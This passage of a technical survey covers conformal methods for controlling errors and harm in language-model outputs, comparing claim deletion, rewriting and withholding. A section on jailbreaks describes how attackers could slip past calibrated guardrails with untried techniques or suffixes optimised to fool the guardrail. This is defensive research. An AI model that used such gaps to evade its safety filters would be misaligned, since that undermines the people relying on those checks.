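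Routing did better at equal cost when the score gap measured confidence in the right answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the Primary was GPT-4.1-nano and the Guardian was GPT-4.1. The Primary alone got 55.9% right for $0.03 per 1,000 questions, and the Guardian alone got 83.3% right for $0.62. At α = 0.10, which allows accuracy to fall at most ten points below the Guardian's, routing got 76.6% right for $0.41, 3.1 points better than random routing at the same cost. At the loosest target, α = 0.25, routing was 1.1 points worse than random.

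In both tests the replies already existed, and the method chose one without editing it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that free text would need specially designed losses. The Guardian in the harm experiment also read the correct harm grades from the dataset, an advantage no deployed system has. A real Guardian would make mistakes, and the guarantee would not cover them because the loss uses the Guardian's own scores.

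### Rewriting harmful passages

*C-SafeGen*, published in October 2026, comes closer to editing. A guardrail model, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, scores the response each time the language model finishes a claim. Unless the "safe" score exceeds the highest harm score by a chosen margin, the system deletes the latest claim and the model writes another. If the model gets stuck, the system adds random noise to the model's internal record of the text so far, which makes the next attempt more varied.

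The operator runs this process on calibration prompts, averages the guardrail's estimated probability of harm, and calculates an upper limit that holds with probability 1 − δ. With 100 prompts, an average of 5% and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 11%. Because the limit applies to the average, there could still be a few severe responses among many mild ones.

Without the added noise, the process does not always produce the same distribution of responses as discarding all the model's unsafe ones, though the paper states that it does. Suppose a response starts equally often with one of two safe claims, A or B. After A, half of the possible second claims are harmful, and after B, none are. Discarding whole unsafe responses leaves twice as many that start with B as with A. Rewriting only the second claim leaves equal numbers, so a larger share of responses start with A, the riskier opening. The limit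 on average harm doesn't depend on this difference, but the difference is a reason to consider resampling the whole response.

*C-SafeGen* had a lower measured risk than five alternatives on two sets of harmful requests. Rewriting took about seven seconds per prompt, or under five when the system stored its earlier calculations, while choosing the safest of ten complete responses took over 40. However, the same guardrail guided the rewriting and measured the risk, so harmful text it failed to recognise counted as safe. The main experiments did not measure how helpful the rewritten responses were. Evidence about how much useful content remains after editing still comes mainly from work on factual errors.

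### When users try to provoke harm

The exchangeability assumption is hardest to defend when users are looking for prompts that break the system. A threshold calibrated on ordinary prompts could meet its target for years and then fail once one effective jailbreak spreads online.

One response is to calibrate on attacks, as *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) does for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, often over several messages. The system scores the conversation after each turn and ends it if the score crosses a threshold. The calibration set contains only malicious conversations, labeled to show where each becomes unsafe. The usual split conformal rule then sets the threshold.

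Zhang and colleagues guarantee that the system stops a chosen share of attacks, which is far more meaningful than a guarantee over all conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is malicious, a system that never intervenes still keeps at least 99.9% of all conversations free of jailbreaks. The drawback of stopping attacks is that the system also ends some harmless users' conversations by mistake.

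The guarantee allows an attacker to change tactics from one message to the next, because only whole conversations have to be exchangeable. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiring randomly chosen teams of testers to attack the model. The guarantee then applies to further attackers from the same pool. It does not cover someone who uses a technique that nobody in the pool would try, or who has learned from earlier attempts what the filter misses. The tests in *C-SafeGen* have a similar gap, because they included nonsense-like suffixes optimised to break the language model but none optimised to fool the guardrail as well.

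Another response is to keep adjusting the threshold. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, extend tail risk control to prompts that arrive one at a time and may follow any pattern, including one chosen by an opponent. After each response, with harm R, the method calculates

ℓ = c + max(R − c, 0)/(1 − β),

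where c is a running estimate of the point at which the worst outcomes begin. It then lowers the threshold by γ(ℓ − α), or raises it if ℓ is below α. Here γ sets the size of the steps.

The paper's toxicity experiment uses β = 0.85, α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05. With these values, a response with a harm of 0.80 gives ℓ = 5.05. If c = 0.05, that response lowers the threshold by 0.2475 and a harmless response raises it by 0.0025, so it takes 99 harmless responses to offset the harmful one.

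The CVaR over T prompts exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, whatever the prompts are. This guarantee holds only over the long run, so it doesn't prevent the first severe response to a new attack. It also requires each released response to be rated before the next update, and few services could afford to have people do this.

In tests with Llama 3.2-3B, the adjusted threshold kept the CVaR close to the target even as the responses became more toxic. A fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 examples also worked, but it was much stricter than necessary. The simulated opponent was easy to defend against because it picked responses with high machine toxicity scores, which a threshold on that score rejects. A real attacker would look for responses that people judge harmful but that get low machine scores.

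## Releasing some answers unchanged and withholding the rest

Conformal Alignment, a method from Gui and colleagues, selects which answers to release from a whole batch at once and withholds the rest. It guarantees that, on average, at most a chosen share of the released answers are unsound. "Alignment" here means only that an output has whatever property the user asks for, such as agreeing with an expert's report.

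### Predicting which answers are sound

The user needs a set of questions with trusted reference answers, and a function that compares the model's answer with the reference. The function returns an alignment score, A, and an answer is sound if A is above a cut-off c. The score could measure how closely a model's report matches a radiologist's, or it could be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with c = 0.

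A new question has no reference answer, so the alignment score of the model's answer is unknown. Gui and colleagues train a small predictor to estimate the score from other information, such as how well the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. They train the predictor on one part of the reference data and keep another for calibration, because the scoring rule must not depend on the calibration answers. As with claim scores, a poor predictor means the method withholds more sound answers, but the guarantee still holds.

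### A p-value for each answer

The method next asks how often unsound answers look as good as the new one. If the calibration set has n answers, sound and unsound together, the conformal p-value of a new answer is

p = (1 + number of unsound calibration answers with a predicted score at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and four new ones. No unsound calibration answer scores as high as the first new answer, so its p-value is 1/100, or 0.01. Two unsound calibration answers score at least as high as the second new answer, 19 as high as the third and 49 as high as the fourth, which gives p-values of 0.03, 0.20 and 0.50.

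The chance that a new answer is unsound and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. The new answer and the n calibration answers form a pool of n + 1. The new answer can be unsound with a p-value of at most t only if it is among the t(n + 1) (rounded down) highest-scoring unsound answers in the pool. Under exchangeability, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 answers, so the probability is at most t.

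Because this probability covers both events, a model that is rarely wrong gets low p-values for all its answers. If only 5 of the 99 calibration answers were unsound, no p-value could exceed 0.06. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) adapts the idea to labelling data and counts only mislabelled calibration examples in both the numerator and the denominator. This gives a stronger guarantee, which holds among the wrong labels alone, but makes the p-values larger. With 59 unsound answers out of 99, the second answer's p-value would rise from 0.03 to 3/60, or 0.05.

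### The Benjamini-Hochberg rule

Gui and colleagues choose which answers to release with the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, a standard procedure from 1995 for testing many hypotheses at once. The rule sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of αk/m. It finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit and releases the first k answers. If every answer with a p-value of at most 0.10 were released instead, as many as 100 unsound answers out of 1,000 new ones could pass on average, and they might outnumber the sound ones.

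For the four answers above and α = 0.10, the comparison is as follows.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.075 | No |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | No |

The method releases two answers. It releases every answer up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit, so if the first two p-values had been 0.03 and 0.04, it would still release both answers, even though the first p-value is above its own limit.

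In effect, the rule releases the largest group of answers whose estimated error rate is within the target. Multiplying an answer's p-value by m estimates how many unsound new answers score at least as high. Releasing two answers lets through about 4 × 0.03 = 0.12 unsound ones, which is 6% of two. Releasing three lets through about 0.8, which is 27% of three.

Whether an answer is released therefore depends on the rest of the batch. An answer with a p-value of 0.03 would pass on its own, because the limit for a batch of one is 0.10. If it arrived with three answers whose p-values were far too high to pass, its limit would be 0.025 and the method would withhold it. Waiting for a batch is also impractical in conversation. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) extends the approach to answers that arrive one at a time, and allows the system to reject an answer it accepted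 earlier. That could work for a queue of reports awaiting a doctor, but in a chat the user would already have read the answer.

### What the false discovery rate leaves open

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of released answers that are unsound, averaged over batches, where a batch with no released answers counts as zero. Gui and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most α for a calibration set of any size if each new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, given the other new examples.

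Earlier work on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, usually measured selective risk instead of the FDR. Selective risk is the expected number of unsound released answers divided by the expected number of released answers. Suppose a system releases nothing in nine batches out of ten, and ten wrong answers in the tenth. Its FDR is 10%, but its selective risk is 100%. Selective risk can also be lower than the FDR. If a system releases one wrong answer per batch in half the batches and 19 correct answers per batch in the other half, its FDR is 50% and its selective risk is 5%.

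Someone reading a released answer would care more about the selective risk. Gui and colleagues prefer the FDR because, when all the model's answers are wrong, every release is an error, so a method can control the selective risk only by releasing nothing. The FDR can still be low in that case if releases are rare, because batches with no releases bring down the average. Bai and Jin (2026) point out in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* that the two measures are close in large batches.

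In a batch of one, the share of released answers that are wrong is either 0 or 1, so the FDR is the probability that the system releases a wrong answer, counted over all questions and not only those it answers. A system can keep this probability low by answering rarely, even if many of its released answers are wrong. A chatbot that applied Conformal Alignment to each question separately would have no stronger guarantee than this.

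### Trivia questions, with the models of 2022 and 2023

The main experiment used 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and two open models from Meta, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, both now several generations old. Each model answered every question 20 times. The first answer was the candidate for release, and the rest helped predict whether it was correct. The predictor was usually a logistic regression on measures of agreement among the 20 answers and the probability the model gave when asked whether its own answer was true. Gui and colleagues averaged their results over 500 runs, each with 500 test questions.

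The FDR stayed near or below the target. The number of released answers depended mostly on the model. About a quarter of LLaMA's answers were wrong, and at a 5% target the method released about half of the correct ones (a power of about 0.50). Out of 100 answers, it would release roughly 40, two of them wrong, and withhold about 37 correct ones along with the other errors. About half of OPT's answers were wrong, and at the same target the method released almost none of the correct ones.

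Gui and colleagues also tested a baseline that relied on the model's own confidence. For a 5% target, it released every answer to which the model gave at least a 95% probability of being true. It exceeded the target FDR and still released fewer of the correct answers than Conformal Alignment did. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, it missed every target. LLaMA, the better model, seemed more overconfident. The most informative signs of a correct answer were simple measures of how many words the repeated answers had in common, while the model's self-assessment and the number of distinct meanings among the answers were among the least informative.

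A few hundred labelled examples were enough for fairly high power. With 500, the experiment used 100 to tune the agreement measures, 250 to train the predictor and 150 for calibration. More data raised power slightly, mainly at strict targets, and reduced variation between runs. One reason strict targets need more data is that no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. With 100 labelled examples, only 30 remain for calibration, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/31. In a batch of 500 with a 5% target, the method must then release at least 323 answers or none. With 150 calibration examples, the minimum falls to 67 answers.

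The correctness labels came from word overlap with the reference, so a correct answer could be labeled an error if its spelling differed. In one of the paper's examples, LLaMA was asked which club Sally Bowles works at in the film *Cabaret* and answered "Kit Kat Klub". The method released this correct answer, but it was labeled an error because the reference has "KitKat". The two real mistakes among the examples, including an answer that gave the number of E tiles in Scrabble as 2 instead of 12, had low predicted scores, and the method withheld them.

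### Chest X-ray reports

The second experiment is closer to the use Gui and colleagues intend, in which doctors receive only the machine-written reports that pass. They joined an image reader to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained the combined model on 43,300 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public hospital dataset. The combined model wrote ten reports for each new image, and the first was the candidate for release.

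The automatic tool CheXbert converted the machine's report and the radiologist's into 14 yes-or-no labels each, one per type of observation. The machine's report counted as sound if at least 12 of the 14 labels matched. The FDR again stayed close to its target, and 500 labelled reports were enough, but power was lower than on the trivia questions.

This standard is a rough substitute for a doctor's judgement. A report can be wrong about any two of the observations, however serious, and still count as sound. The labels do not distinguish between "absent", "uncertain" and "not mentioned". In one of the paper's examples, the method correctly withheld a report that described a normal-sized heart as substantially enlarged. In another, it released a report that left out the mild degenerative changes the radiologist had seen in the spine. A 5% target limits disagreement with CheXbert's labels, and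 Gui and colleagues acknowledge that those labels can differ from human evaluation. They suggest repeating the work with human labels.

### The alternative of several answers

Gui and colleagues compare selection with two other approaches. One is Conformal Language Modeling, in which Quach and colleagues give the reader a set of answers. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a new answer.
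2. The method discards the answer if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to one already in the set.
3. The method stops if its confidence in the whole set is high enough, or if it has reached the maximum number of attempts.

Quach and colleagues use Learn-Then-Test to calibrate the three thresholds together. For all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets, the output contains an acceptable answer for at least a share 1 − α of questions. If no combination of thresholds passes the test, the method reports that it can't meet the target.

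Gui and colleagues ran the method on TriviaQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat to show how hard it can be to pick out the acceptable answer in a set. When asked about losing two tennis sets 6–0, it returned only "bagel", which is correct. When asked for the name of the brothel in *The Best Little Whorehouse in Texas*, it returned "chicken ranch", "miss monas", "miss mona's" and "miss monas bordello". The first is correct, but a reader can't tell that from the set. More than 40% of the sets had four or more distinct items, and for nearly 30% of the questions, acceptable answers made up less than a fifth of the set. The count of distinct items probably exaggerates the confusion, since three of the four names in this example are variants of one answer, but the low share of acceptable answers is harder to discount.

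Quach and colleagues also mark phrases that are likely to be correct on their own, with a separate guarantee, which helps somewhat with longer texts. Later work has tried to make the sets smaller and more reliable. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) first calibrates how many answers to sample so that at most a share α of questions lack an acceptable one. If even the maximum number of samples is not enough, the method reports that the target is out of reach. Otherwise, it filters out uncertain answers, using a threshold that removes the acceptable ones for at most a share β of the remaining questions. The total failure rate is at most α + β − αβ.

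With both rates at 5%, this limit is 9.75%. On TriviaQA, the sets from five open models lacked an acceptable answer between 7.7% and 8.9% of the time. On CoQA, the reported results use α = 25%, so the limit is 28.75% even with β at 5%.

### Does selection preserve information?

Gui and colleagues argue that the other approach, claim deletion, makes answers vague, but they did not run a deletion filter on their own questions. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection in *COIN*.

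The biographies shortened by Mohri and Hashimoto's filter show that editing loses information, but withholding does too. At a power of 0.50, the method discards half of the sound answers, along with anything true in the unsound ones.

When selection withholds an answer, it also withholds any correct statements in it. This loss is small for trivia questions, because an answer such as "de Havilland" contains only one fact, and if it is wrong, deletion would leave nothing useful either. An X-ray report makes many statements. If it describes the lungs correctly and the heart wrongly, selection withholds both descriptions, while a good deletion filter could keep the first. The argument for selection is therefore strongest for short answers and for texts that lose their value when a part is missing.

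### Later rules for choosing the threshold

Several successors replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold on uncertainty, so the system can judge each answer as it arrives. One of them, COIN, picks the loosest threshold at which an upper confidence limit on the error rate is within the target, as *IntroConformal* does, but it counts errors only among the answers that would pass. It aims to keep the selective risk below α for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets.

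Dong and Shinnou (2026) use nearly the same method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. For their guarantee to cover K thresholds at once, each limit must hold with probability 1 − δ/K, and the user must fix the list of thresholds in advance. Their printed algorithm instead tries every observed score as a threshold and uses the full δ each time, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

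Confidence limits need a lot of evidence. At a 5% target with δ = 0.05 and a single threshold, Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 passing calibration answers without an error. The Clopper-Pearson limit, which is exact for yes-or-no outcomes, requires 59. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, propose a rule that requires only 20. It accepts the k most certain calibration answers, for the largest k that satisfies

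(errors among the k answers + 1) / k ≤ α.

The test of LEC used 8,000 TriviaQA questions, half of them for calibration. Results are averages over 500 random splits. The table gives the share of correct answers that were released. A dash means the rule found no usable threshold.

| Model | Hoeffding, 5% target | Clopper-Pearson, 5% | LEC, 5% | LEC, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | – | – | – | 65% |
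| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 24% | 27% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | – | 62% | 72% | 100% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53% | 71% | 75% | 96% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

At the 5% target, LEC released up to ten percentage points more of the correct answers than the Clopper-Pearson rule, but the choice of model mattered far more. LLaMA-3.1-70B was so accurate that meeting the 5% target required withholding almost no answers. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Gui and colleagues, because LEC's tests measured correctness by similarity of meaning and used many more calibration answers.

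COIN reports that its method releases many more correct answers than Conformal Alignment and attributes the difference to the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. That explanation is doubtful because the rule, written as an estimate of the error rate, is almost the same as LEC's. Both count the calibration errors above a threshold and add one. LEC then divides by the number of calibration answers that pass, while Benjamini-Hochberg divides by the number of new answers that pass, scaled to the size of the calibration set. In large batches, the two should give similar thresholds when they use the same scores. The differences in power may instead come from the scores, or from the data that Conformal Alignment sets aside to train its predictor.

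LEC gains its advantage over confidence limits by giving up some certainty. Its theorem states that the selective risk is at most α for a calibration set of any size, but this bound does not hold in general. Suppose 6% of a model's answers are wrong and the uncertainty score is pure noise. Then 6% of released answers will be wrong at any threshold. With a 5% target, LEC should release nothing, but it will release some answers if the 20 most certain calibration answers are all correct, which has a 29% chance of happening. The FDR avoids this problem by counting empty batches as zero.

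The proof treats the new answer like the calibration answers, although only the calibration answers determined the threshold. Conformal risk control allows this only when the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter, but here withholding a correct answer raises the loss. With thousands of calibration answers and useful scores, the error rate is likely to exceed the target only slightly, if at all. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one model's average error rate was 4.97% at a 5% target.

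Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, claim only the weaker guarantee, that the error rate is controlled as the calibration set grows without limit. They require the condition to hold at the chosen threshold and at every stricter candidate. With a 15% error target, 14.3% of released answers were wrong on CoQA and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The system released 46.2% of all answers on CoQA and 58.7% on MedMCQA, about six and seven percentage points more than a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality.

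### Trying again before withholding

A system can also withhold fewer answers by passing doubtful questions to a second model. LEC calibrates both models' thresholds together, because calibrating each one separately did not keep the combined error rate within the target. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, Qwen2.5-3B alone released 20.3% of its answers. With LLaMA-3.1-8B as a backup, the system released 33.9%, only slightly more than the roughly 33.4% that LLaMA released alone. The main benefit was less use of the larger model, since the smaller one supplied about half of the released answers.

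*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a language model as a judge and retrieves documents to recover cases where it would otherwise abstain. In tests with four judges, two answering models and four datasets, the average FDR was at or below the target in all 32 combinations, including those with the smallest judge.

### Errors that come in degrees

Conformal Alignment treats a report with three wrong labels the same as one with ten. Bai and Jin's method, SCoRE, extends it to errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1. SCoRE limits the average error per released answer, and again counts a batch with no releases as zero error.

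SCoRE replaces p-values with e-values. For each of the m new answers, it uses the calibration data to construct a non-negative number E, the e-value, whose product with the answer's unknown error L has an expected value of at most 1. It then releases the k answers with the highest e-values, for the largest k at which all of them are at least m/(αk). Each released answer contributes L/k to the average error of the released answers, and because its E is at least m/(αk), this contribution is at most αLE/m. The sum of αLE/m over all m answers has an expected value of at most α, so the expected average error is also at most α.

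Bai and Jin used the chest X-rays again but measured error more finely, as a weighted sum of the findings a report misses and the ones it wrongly includes. They used only 100 reports for calibration and 200 to train the predictor. Over 100 runs, the average error among released reports stayed within the target. In separate simulations, rules based on confidence limits also met their targets but released far fewer answers.

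They also tried to make selection favour informative reports. One version prioritised reports expected to have many correct labels for findings that are definitely present or absent, rather than uncertain or unmentioned. This made no significant difference on the X-rays, probably because it hardly changed the method's ranking of the reports.

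## Deletion and withholding compared at the same error rate

A company that deletes doubtful claims and one that withholds doubtful answers may give readers text of very different reliability, even if both set a 5% error target, because the two guarantees measure errors against different totals.

### What a 5% target covers

Claim deletion limits faulty texts as a share of all questions. An empty text never counts as faulty, but someone reading a non-empty answer wants to know how likely that answer is to contain an error. Rehman and Yeh connect the two quantities:

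P(no unsupported claim) = P(empty) + P(non-empty) · P(no unsupported claim | non-empty).

If the left-hand side is at least 1 − α, it follows that

P(unsupported claim | non-empty) ≤ α / P(non-empty).

With α = 0.05, this limit is 5% if every answer keeps some text, 10% if half of them do, and 50% if one in ten does. When GPT-4o-mini answered Natural Questions from retrieved documents, a filter with this α left text in 9.7% of the answers, so the guarantee allowed errors in up to 52% of those. The measured error rate in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* was lower, at 28%, or about 37% if one pools the test splits.

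Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) leaves a similar gap, because a batch with no released answers counts as error-free. The gap is usually small in large batches, but with one answer per batch, FDR control guarantees the same thing as deletion, that at most a share α of all questions end in a faulty text.

There are therefore two standards for comparing the methods. The all-questions standard requires that at most α of all questions receive a faulty text, while the released-text standard requires that at most α of the released texts be faulty.

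### The minimum share to withhold

How many answers must a system withhold to meet the released-text standard? Kotte derives a minimum from the base error rate, μ. Suppose the system releases a share p of its answers. The errors among them make up at most αp of all answers. The withheld answers are a share 1 − p, and at worst all of them are wrong. Together these must account for every error, so

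μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

which rearranges to

share withheld = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong and the target is 10%. The formula gives 22.2%, so the system must withhold at least 23 answers. If all 23 are wrong, 7 of the remaining 77 are wrong, or 9.1%. The all-questions standard requires withholding only μ − α = 20%, or 20 answers, which leaves 10 wrong answers among the remaining 80.

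A system can withhold so few answers only if all of them are wrong. If its score is unrelated to correctness, 30% of the released answers will be wrong however few it releases, so it can meet the released-text standard only by withholding everything. It could meet the all-questions standard by releasing a random third of its answers, because only 10 of every 100 questions would then lead to a wrong answer.

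When answers can be partly wrong, even a perfect score may not achieve the minimum withholding rate. In one of Kotte's examples, the losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is an average loss of 0.25. The formula gives a minimum of one third of answers withheld, but even with a perfect ranking, the system has to withhold half, because withholding a half-wrong answer removes only half an error. If no loss can exceed some M below 1, the denominator becomes M − α and the minimum rises.

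The table shows the minimum for two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, at a 10% target.

| Dataset | Base error, 3 billion parameters | Minimum withheld | Base error, 72 billion | Minimum withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL (finding names in news) | 42% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 50% | 27% | 19% |
| Natural Questions | 84% | 82% | 70% | 67% |
| MMLU (humanities exams) | 35% | 28% | 17% | 8% |

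A better model lowers the minimum directly, whereas a better score only brings the system closer to it.

Kotte also tested how often a system could guarantee a strict error target in practice. The tests covered 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with six open models, eight datasets, and targets from 5% to 20%. A combination counted as certified if, at some threshold, the upper confidence limit on the error rate among released answers was within the target. A limit based on Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 combinations, one that accounts for the variance of the errors certified 72, and a test based on sequential betting certified 80, or 11%.

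Of those 80, 72 came from the 88 combinations whose errors varied little in size. Only one task, extracting structured records from documents, passed at a 10% target for every size of Qwen2.5, and the models made few errors on it anyway. Even at a 40% target, the best of the three methods certified only 13% of the question-answering combinations.

The systems that did answer often withheld much more than the minimum. In an earlier run of the experiments, Qwen2.5-14B had a base error rate of 34% on TriviaQA. The best score for this dataset measured how often repeated answers agreed. Using it, the model withheld 27% of its answers at a 20% target, where the minimum is 17.5%, and 99% at a 10% target, where the minimum is 27%. The score ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 82% of the time, which was apparently not enough to pick out a large group of answers with few errors.

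### Thresholds on new datasets

The same formula helps explain why Kotte's thresholds missed their target in 14 of 16 transfers to other datasets. Thresholds calibrated on news articles were applied to text from social media and Wikipedia, and thresholds calibrated on trivia were applied to Google search queries. The base error on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so meeting a 10% target required withholding at least 33% to 82% of the answers, depending on the base error. When the threshold for Qwen2.5-14B was transferred from TriviaQA to Natural Questions, for example, 44% of the released answers were wrong. In the two transfers that met the target, the system released almost nothing.

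Adjusting the threshold after each answer also failed in 14 of 16 transfers, at all seven step sizes. This method moves the error rate over all questions, including those with withheld answers, towards α, so the error rate among released answers tends towards α divided by the share released. Empty answers have the same effect under deletion.

A monitor that also used correctness labels for the withheld answers met the target in all 16 transfers. It released an answer only when the evidence so far showed that the threshold was safe. Someone has to check the withheld answers too, which removes much of the benefit of automation. But Kotte proves that no method that learns only from released answers can guarantee the target after an arbitrary change, because the first answer it releases may be wrong. Kotte recommends measuring the base error rate on a sample of the new questions before calibrating.

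### GPT-4's biographies under both standards

Combining Kotte's formula with Mohri and Hashimoto's results gives a comparison that neither paper makes. About 75% of GPT-4's biographies contained at least one false claim. With an 80% target (α = 0.20), deletion kept about half the claims. The table shows the best possible result from withholding on the same biographies, per 100 questions.

| Method | Texts released | Without errors | Faulty | Faulty share of released texts |
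|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding, all-questions standard | 45 | 25 | 20 | 44% |
| Withholding, released-text standard | 31 | 25 | 6 | 20% |
| Deletion | nearly 100, shortened | nearly 80 | 20 | slightly over 20% |

To match deletion's formal guarantee, a system must withhold at least 0.75 − 0.20, or 55%, of the biographies, but 44% of those it releases could then be faulty. Deletion left a much smaller share of its released biographies faulty, because most lost around half their claims and few can have been empty. The released-text standard is therefore a fairer comparison, and it requires withholding at least (0.75 − 0.20)/0.80, or 68.75%, of the biographies.

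These minimums assume a perfect score. With a random score, the system would have to withhold 73% of answers under the all-questions standard and all of them under the released-text standard.

The base error rate comes from only 50 biographies. If 30% of the biographies start without errors, as in the paper's introduction, the minimums fall to 50% and 62.5%. Kotte also gives a correction for estimating the base error from a sample. With 50 biographies and 90% confidence, it lowers the 68.75% minimum to about 47%, which still leaves a large share of readers without an answer.

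Withholding 69% of the answers is not directly comparable to deleting 50% of the claims. Suppose 100 readers each request a different biography, and each biography has 20 claims. Deleting half the claims from every biography leaves 1,000 claims, 10 for each reader. Withholding half the biographies also leaves 1,000 claims, but 50 readers get 20 each and the other 50 get none.

When biographies differ in length, withholding the faulty ones tends to remove a larger share of the claims than of the biographies, because a longer text is more likely to contain an error. Suppose half the biographies have 5 claims and half have 20, and each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false. Then 36% of the biographies are free of errors, but they contain only 22% of the claims. A useful way to compare deletion and withholding would be to report the number of true claims that reach readers per question,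 along with the share of readers who get nothing.

On that measure, deletion probably does better than withholding for these biographies. It kept about half the claims with an imperfect claim score, while withholding could release at most 31% of the answers even with a perfect score. The two methods are closer on the other two datasets, which both have a 90% target.

| Dataset | Answers with an error | Claims deleted | Minimum withheld, all-questions standard | Minimum withheld, released-text standard |
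|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 75% | half | 55% | 69% |
| Natural Questions | 25% | a quarter | 15% | 17% |
| MATH | 25% | a tenth | 15% | 17% |

On Natural Questions, deletion removed a larger share of the text than a perfect selector would have, so withholding could have been the better choice with a good enough answer score.

The difference between the datasets comes from how errors are spread. Withholding can never produce more error-free texts than the model wrote, and only 25 in 100 biographies were error-free. Deletion can make a faulty text error-free by removing its false claims, and it raised the number to nearly 80. When most answers are already error-free, deletion has fewer to correct and may damage more good answers than it corrects faulty ones.

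### How good would selection have to be?

No published experiment appears to compare claim deletion with FDR-controlled selection on the same outputs. In the closest test, Emmenegger and colleagues compared deletion with a method that can choose among 20 answers.

Rehman and Yeh report how many of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported before filtering, and how many were non-empty and fully supported afterwards. These figures allow a partial comparison, because they can be used to calculate the power (the share of sound answers released) selection would need to give readers as many fully supported texts as deletion did. The table shows this power for Natural Questions, where 65% of the unfiltered answers were fully supported.

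| Deletion's target | Non-empty answers | Error rate among them | Questions with a fully supported text | Power that selection needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 22% | 62% | 95% |
| 85% | 63% | 18% | 52% | 79% |
| 90% | 51% | 15% | 43% | 66% |
| 92.5% | 36% | 14% | 31% | 47% |
| 95% | 17% | 11% | 15% | 24% |

To match deletion at the 80% target, selection would have to release almost every sound answer. At the 95% target, it would have to release only a quarter of them, provided that no more than 11% of the released answers were faulty. The released answers would also be complete, whereas the non-empty answers left by deletion kept about 62% of their claims on average. The corresponding share of sound answers released, or power, at the 95% target is 43% on HotpotQA and 57% on TriviaQA.

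These levels look achievable. In separate experiments on TriviaQA with a 5% error target, Conformal Alignment released about half of LLaMA-2's correct answers, and the LEC rule released 75% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's. However, those experiments used short answers, different labels and much larger calibration sets. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on only 30 answers, so with a 5% target and a batch of 30, FDR control would have to release either no answers or at least 20. Deletion was also at a disadvantage because its claim score measured relevance more than truth. A better score would raise the power that selection needs.

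A direct experiment could settle this with fairly little work. It would test both methods on one set of answers and labels, and derive the answer score from the claim scores, for example by multiplying them. Both methods would then have the same information, so any difference would come from how they use it.

### Who loses information

Deletion shortens most of the biographies, whereas selection withholds the whole answer from a smaller group of readers. These readers often ask about obscure subjects, where models make more mistakes and other sources may also be hard to find. The difference shrinks at strict targets, because deletion then also leaves many questions with no text.

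Deletion works best on long biographies, because their claims are mostly independent and almost every long answer contains some error. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with 5 claims has a 10% chance of containing an error, while one with 50 claims has a 64% chance. At a 10% target under the released-text standard, a selector could release all the short answers but would have to withhold at least 60% of the long ones, even though the claims are equally reliable. Huang and colleagues also consider a single yes-or-no judgement inadequate for an answer that mixes supported and unsupported claims.

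Goren and colleagues give an example of a reasonable answer with one costly wrong detail. In a February 2023 demonstration, Google's chatbot Bard said that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the Solar System, which was wrong by nearly two decades. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. Withholding the answer would have prevented the error, but so would removing the words "very first", and readers would still have learned that the telescope had photographed such a planet. Deleting claims or making them vaguer also leaves readers with something to read, and AI judges rated shortened biographies more useful than refusals.

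When a filter deletes a doubtful step from a proof, it also has to delete the steps that depend on it, which often removes the conclusion. With a 90% target on GPT-4's MATH solutions, such a filter left about 58% of questions with a sound solution that reached the right answer. Before filtering, 72% of the solutions were free of errors. If nearly all of those reached the right answer, selection would beat the filter by releasing more than about 80% of them. That level is not extreme, since LEC released more than 80% of the correct answers for three of five models at a 10% error target on trivia questions, but nobody has shown that scores for mathematical solutions are as good.

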